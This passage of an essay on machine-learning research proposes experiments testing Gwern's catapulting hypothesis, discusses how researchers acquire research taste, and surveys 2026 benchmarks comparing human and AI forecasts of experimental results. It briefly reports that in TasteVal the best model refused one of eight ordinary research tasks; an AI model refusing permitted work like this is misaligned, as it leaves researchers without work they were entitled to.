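| Mandal and colleagues | 1.8 billion | 100 million tokens | 18 |
| Gwern's proposal | 10 to 100 trillion | about 100 million words | roughly 100,000 to 1 million |
| A person, counting each synapse as a weight | 100 trillion | 200 million tokens | 500,000 |

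The reply is legitimate for now, but if supporters can repeat it after every failure, they will be like Lakatos's astronomer, who always had another reason why nobody had seen the planet. The table also shows how to test the reply cheaply. If the number of weights per token is what matters, researchers can raise it by shrinking the dataset instead of building a larger model. Gwern himself proposes starting with arithmetic and small images. Three experiments, each more expensive than the last, would answer most of the excuses.

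1. Arithmetic. Train networks of 4 million to 4 billion weights on 40,000 tokens of ordinary sums. The largest would have 100,000 weights per token, as in Gwern's proposal, and 10,000 passes would take less than a day on one high-end chip. Test them on sums with more digits and long chains of carrying. Compare steady and cyclical learning rates, each with normal and heavy weight decay, and include an ensemble with the same total number of weights. Then repeat the comparison with several sizes of dataset, to see whether catapulting changes the exponent. Run every method on modular addition too, where networks can grok. If the catapulting method fails even there, the researchers should look for a bug before blaming the hypothesis.
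2. Small images. Use the same comparison to train image classifiers on CIFAR-10, and attack each one with adversarial examples designed for it. Gwern says that hardly any other theory predicts that a small network will resist them just because it trained for a long time on an unusual schedule, so success here would be a distinctive result.
3. Text. Keep the 100 million tokens of *q0* and train models of 1.8, 18 and 180 billion weights. A hundred passes with the largest would take about a fiftieth of the compute used for Chinchilla. Score them on problems that today's best small models get wrong, and compare each with an ensemble of the same total size.

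Supporters would have to state beforehand how many passes are enough, which problems count as hard, and roughly how many weights per token a model needs before it starts to generalise. If the arithmetic networks reached that ratio and the exponent didn't change, supporters could no longer blame too few weights per token. They could still say that language needs a larger model in absolute terms, which the third experiment would test. If catapulting's advantage over ensembles didn't grow between 1.8 and 180 billion weights, there would be little reason to spend billions of dollars on a model with 100 trillion. If it did grow, a laboratory could use the trend to forecast the advantage at the next size up, and check that forecast before paying for the full experiment.

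## How do researchers acquire taste, and can it be tested?

Gwern calls his own hypothesis "unlikely", but researchers still have to decide whether its arithmetic test is worth a day of computing. They have to decide before they have the test's results, so they rely on judgement. Research taste is the part of that judgement they have learned.

Neel Nanda, whose interpretability team stopped prioritizing autoencoders, uses "taste" broadly to cover choosing a problem, telling an interesting anomaly from noise, designing an experiment that will give a clear answer, and knowing when to drop a line of work. People notice the intuition, a quick sense that an idea is promising or a dead end. Nanda also includes technical knowledge, an understanding of what the field needs, and enough conviction to continue after bad early results. He warns that researchers usually develop conviction well before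 good intuition.

### Learning from slow feedback

Nanda compares training one's intuition to training a network, which needs many varied examples. Someone who designs two experiments a week sees about a hundred results a year. Someone who picks a new project every six months sees only two, and each also depends on luck and on how well they did the work. Intuition for choosing projects should therefore develop more slowly than intuition for designing experiments.

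A mentor can shorten the wait for feedback. Before asking which of two experiments to run, a student writes down the answer they expect and the mentor's likely reasons. A wrong guess reveals within minutes a consideration the student missed. Nanda suggests reading papers the same way, guessing the results before looking, though journals publish few failures. He also recommends reviewing past decisions and asking whether luck, execution or judgement explains each outcome.

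A student who learns to predict a mentor perfectly also acquires the mentor's mistakes. In 2016, for example, most mentors would have taught that batch normalisation works by reducing internal covariate shift. Learning to predict experimental results is slower, but those results don't depend on the mentor's opinions.

Early in a project, Nanda advises keeping most of one's belief on explanations nobody has thought of yet. Otherwise, evidence can make a researcher too confident in the known explanations. Suppose a researcher considers explanation A twice as likely as B, then observes something that has a probability of 80% under A and 20% under B. If those are the only options, belief in A rises to 89%. But if the researcher starts with 20% on A, 10% on B and 70% on "something else", and guesses that something else would produce the observation 40% of the time, belief in A rises only to 35%.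 Function-vector heads are an example of an explanation that was missing at the time, since nobody had described them when Olsson and colleagues made their broad claim about induction heads in 2022.

### Pursuing an idea without believing it

A researcher can reasonably work on an idea that is probably false. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wrote about the "economy of research" in the 1870s, and later argued that a hypothesis that is easy to test may deserve to be tested first even if it is unlikely, because the question can be settled quickly. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Larry Laudan distinguished the context of acceptance, in which scientists decide what to believe, from the context of pursuit, in which they decide what to work on. He thought it rational to pursue a theory that is solving problems quickly even when an older rival has solved more. One of his examples was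 John Dalton's atomic theory, whose promise attracted chemists before it had achieved much.

Suppose an idea has a 5% chance of being right and, if right, would save twenty researchers twenty weeks each, or 400 weeks in total. Finding out for certain would take one person a year, say 50 working weeks. The expected saving is 5% of 400, or 20 weeks, so starting that year of work now would lose 30 weeks on average.

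But suppose there is also a one-week trial that correct ideas pass 80% of the time and wrong ideas pass 10% of the time.

| | Chance | Belief afterwards | Expected saving from the full year | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial passes | 13.5% | 30% | 119 weeks | Spend the year |
| Trial fails | 86.5% | 1% | 5 weeks | Stop |

After subtracting the time spent on the trial and on the year that sometimes follows, this plan gains about 8 weeks on average. The idea is therefore worth a week's trial, but not a year of work unless it passes. Even then it is more likely false than true, so the researcher should pursue it without accepting it. The plan works only if the trial is informative. If wrong ideas passed 80% of the time, as right ones do, the probability that the idea is true would still be 5% after a pass, and the week would be wasted.

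### The cues people go by

The 5% has to come from somewhere, and in practice people get it from a few rough cues.

Elegance is informative when it leaves researchers less room to adjust a theory to fit the data. General relativity had nothing Einstein could tune to fit Mercury's orbit. The information bottleneck also had an elegant formula, but the results depended on how researchers chose to measure information. People seem to give elegance too much credit. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) picked out pairs of ideas in which the more mathematical one had worked less well, and human experts often wrongly predicted that it would work better.

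Explaining many facts is strong support for an idea only if the facts are independent, the idea doesn't need a separate assumption for each one, and it wouldn't have fitted the opposite facts equally well. In Gwern's account, sleep and savants each need their own assumption, so explaining them adds little support.

Resemblance to the brain has been a good source of network designs, including Fukushima's forerunner of convolutional networks, but it is weaker evidence about how networks work. Brains and networks may both have edge detectors because the world is full of edges. A shared quirk that can't be explained by the data would be stronger evidence.

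The track record of someone proposing a hypothesis is useful when it consists of many dated forecasts about similar questions, but usually it consists of one or two famous successes. If a thousand researchers each made three bold predictions by tossing a coin, about 125 would get all three right, and people would remember them. Gwern was right that larger models would keep improving, which is a reason to take his forecasts about scale seriously. It is weaker evidence that he is right about why people generalise.

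### Taste or fashion?

A field's shared taste may also be little more than habit. Ali Rahimi of Google said in a prize acceptance speech at NIPS, the field's main conference, in December 2017 that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). He meant that researchers relied on tricks that worked but nobody understood.

Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that the charge was insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that inventing new tricks is also a proper goal, and that useful devices have nearly always come before the theory that explains them. He compared sticking to well-understood methods to looking for lost car keys under a streetlight. The title of Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) uses the same image.

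In his *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi said he wanted "simple experiments and simple theorems", not more mathematics, so that newcomers could learn what experts like LeCun had picked up from years of building models. This is a complaint about taste, since a skill that nobody can put into words can be passed on only by apprenticeship. MindBlog (2018) quotes François Chollet, also at Google, saying that people adopted favorite ways of setting the learning rate without understanding why one was better. It also quotes Rahimi's remedy of deleting the parts of an algorithm one at a time to see what each contributed.

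In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt complained that authors often presented speculation as explanation, and that later papers cited it as established fact. Internal covariate shift was one of their examples. They did not object to speculation that was labelled as such, and praised the paper that introduced dropout for keeping its comparison with sexual reproduction in a separate section on motivation.

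Ablations are now routine in papers on new methods, and research on the edge of stability and μP has made choosing a learning rate less dependent on folklore. But Rahimi's remedy doesn't address Lipton and Steinhardt's complaint. Batch normalisation would have passed any ablation, because removing it made training worse, even though the explanation of why it helped was wrong.

Critics keep making the charge. VentureBeat later quoted the researcher Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who objected to LeCun's comparison of deep learning with the telescope and the steam engine because, he said, such engineering rested on well-understood science. LeCun has the better case on the history, since Thomas Newcomen's steam engine preceded thermodynamics by more than a century. But steam engineers didn't claim to have a theory of heat before they had one, and Lipton and Steinhardt were worried about false claims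 of that kind.

### Can anyone pick the better idea?

If taste is more than fashion, people who have it should predict results better than chance. Wen and colleagues took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safeguards, and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. Five specialists voted on each of 45 pairs, and the majority was right on 22, slightly worse than chance. The researchers also trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for searching the literature. It was right on 29.

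With only 45 pairs, random guessing could score between about 35% and 65%, so the experts may have had some skill that the test missed. The system's 77% is much more reliable because it comes from the full set of 1,585 pairs. The experts also had little taste in common. Each agreed with the majority 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if five people chose at random.

Three studies from 2026 compared people and AI on related questions:

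- Ren, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ArchitectureIQ*, described an artificial dataset and three ways of training a network on it, and asked which would work best. Ten researchers answered 50 questions each.
- Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *SciPredict*, asked for the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology.
- Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Nobody had carried the proposals out, so the right answer was the one that experienced researchers preferred.

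| Study | Right answer set by | People | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Measured results | 49% | 64% |
| Ren and colleagues | Measured results | 51% on average, 66% at best | 76% at best |
| Sehwag and colleagues | Measured results | About 20% | 14% to 26% |
| Baig and colleagues | Other researchers' preferences | 77% | 60% at best |

The best AI systems match or beat people when experiments decide the answer, but do worse when people's preferences decide it. People may still be better at judging a question's importance, which no benchmark score measures. Or researchers may agree with one another because they follow the same fashion. That agreement looks fragile in Baig and colleagues' data. Researchers agreed only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals, and the 77% figure applies to pairs chosen because someone felt strongly about them.

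In Sehwag and colleagues' test, people had one clear advantage over the models, which was knowing when their predictions were likely to be right. Experts also rated how predictable each result was without doing the experiment, and their accuracy rose from about 5% on the results they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time, however predictable they rated the result. An expert's prediction is therefore much more useful when the expert also says how confident they are.

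The newest AI systems can already help choose among methods. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), models estimated how much each of 269 proposed changes would alter a score. The best model got the direction right 82% of the time, but it explained only half the variation and underestimated the large effects. In *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026), using such predictions to decide which candidates to run raised a research agent's average score from 0.684 to 0.711. Letting the predictor run small pilot experiments first, as in the one-week trial, raised it to 0.729.

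*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested a longer stretch of research. Experts and models each had 40 hours on one chip to improve a result, and a separate AI wrote all the code so that only their choice of experiments mattered. The best model refused one of the eight tasks. On the other seven, it needed on average 2.3 times less computing than the best expert to reach the same score, though with so few tasks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.4. Neither the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified nor the experts' submissions contained a structural idea that was new to the literature.

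### Methods are easier to score than explanations

Jaffe and Sherburn gave everyone the problem, so they didn't measure how well people choose problems. Nearly all these studies also concern methods, because methods can be scored. Wen and colleagues filtered out papers about "understanding" before they began. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a small model that picked the better of two ideas 77% of the time, against 61% for GPT-5. But they too defined the better idea as the one with the higher benchmark score. Someone who believed in internal covariate shift could still have done very well on such tests, because the theory led to a method that worked.

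Ren and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Neither worked examples nor longer reasoning improved the models' answers much. The models seldom detected when switching datasets changed which recipe was best. Ren and colleagues conclude that this intuition is still closer to alchemy than to science.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) comes closer to testing judgment about explanations, since it asks models for the probability that an experiment will support a given hypothesis in biology. The closest test in machine learning is Kanke's *rTaste* (2026). Six models read recent papers and proposed 415 small experiments, each with a hypothesis and a threshold that its main result had to pass. The models forecast the results and ranked their proposals. A separate AI then attempted every experiment, regardless of rank.

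The experiment the models ranked first was the most valuable of their five 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But picking the experiment they had written down first worked about as well, so the ranking may have added nothing. Three AI models judged the experiments' value, including two of the six that took the test. No human took the test.

Other benchmarks score a model by whether it chooses what researchers chose. *IdeaTaste* (2026) found that AI agents propose many of the same directions as a field's researchers, but seldom the same concrete approaches. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, compare models' preferences with authors' plans for future work. They don't treat the authors' choices as correct, which is sensible because a field's preferences can be wrong. In 2017, a model that shared the field's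 taste would have recommended the information bottleneck theory, whose main claims about deep learning were later disputed.

Nobody has yet tested whether anyone can tell which big-picture hypotheses will hold up. This is hard to test because there are few such hypotheses and each takes years to settle. A feasible substitute would be to collect narrower findings that each have two rival explanations and an experiment that could distinguish them, then ask researchers to predict the result before running the experiment.

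### Writing it down first

Researchers can test themselves without a benchmark by writing down, before an experiment, what they expect, how confident they are, and which result would change their mind. Someone about to run the arithmetic test of catapulting might write: "I give a 10% chance that its errors fall faster with more data than the ensemble's do, by at least 0.05 in the exponent. If I haven't seen this by 1 April, I will stop." The deadline keeps them from spending a year on a project meant to take a week.

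The Brier score is a simple way to grade such forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. The 10% forecast scores 0.01 if the answer is no and 0.81 if it is yes, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. Kanke's models averaged 0.192, compared with 0.240 for someone who knew only how often such experiments passed.

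Four of Kanke's experiments tested whether a language model's own errors harm its output more than random errors of the same size. The reviewers thought all four results supported the idea, but only three passed the thresholds set for them. The threshold was a difference of 5 percentage points in those three and 8 in the fourth. A researcher should therefore write down the size of effect they expect and how they will interpret a result that falls just short. It also helps to measure the noise first. Jaffe and Sherburn's strongest experts began by checking how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation.

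There is little direct evidence that writing down predictions improves research. When Jaffe and Sherburn made one model keep thinking between experiments, it began to predict numerical results and list reasons for stopping a run early. It then used compute about 1.4 times as efficiently, but the margin of error included no gain, and the model was also reading more widely.

The better argument for writing predictions down is that it makes mistakes hard to overlook. In an adversarial collaboration, an opponent watches for those mistakes, but giving a colleague a copy of the prediction takes much less effort. Nanda's team had expected autoencoders to beat a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, which made it harder for them to treat a good score on familiar prompts as a success.
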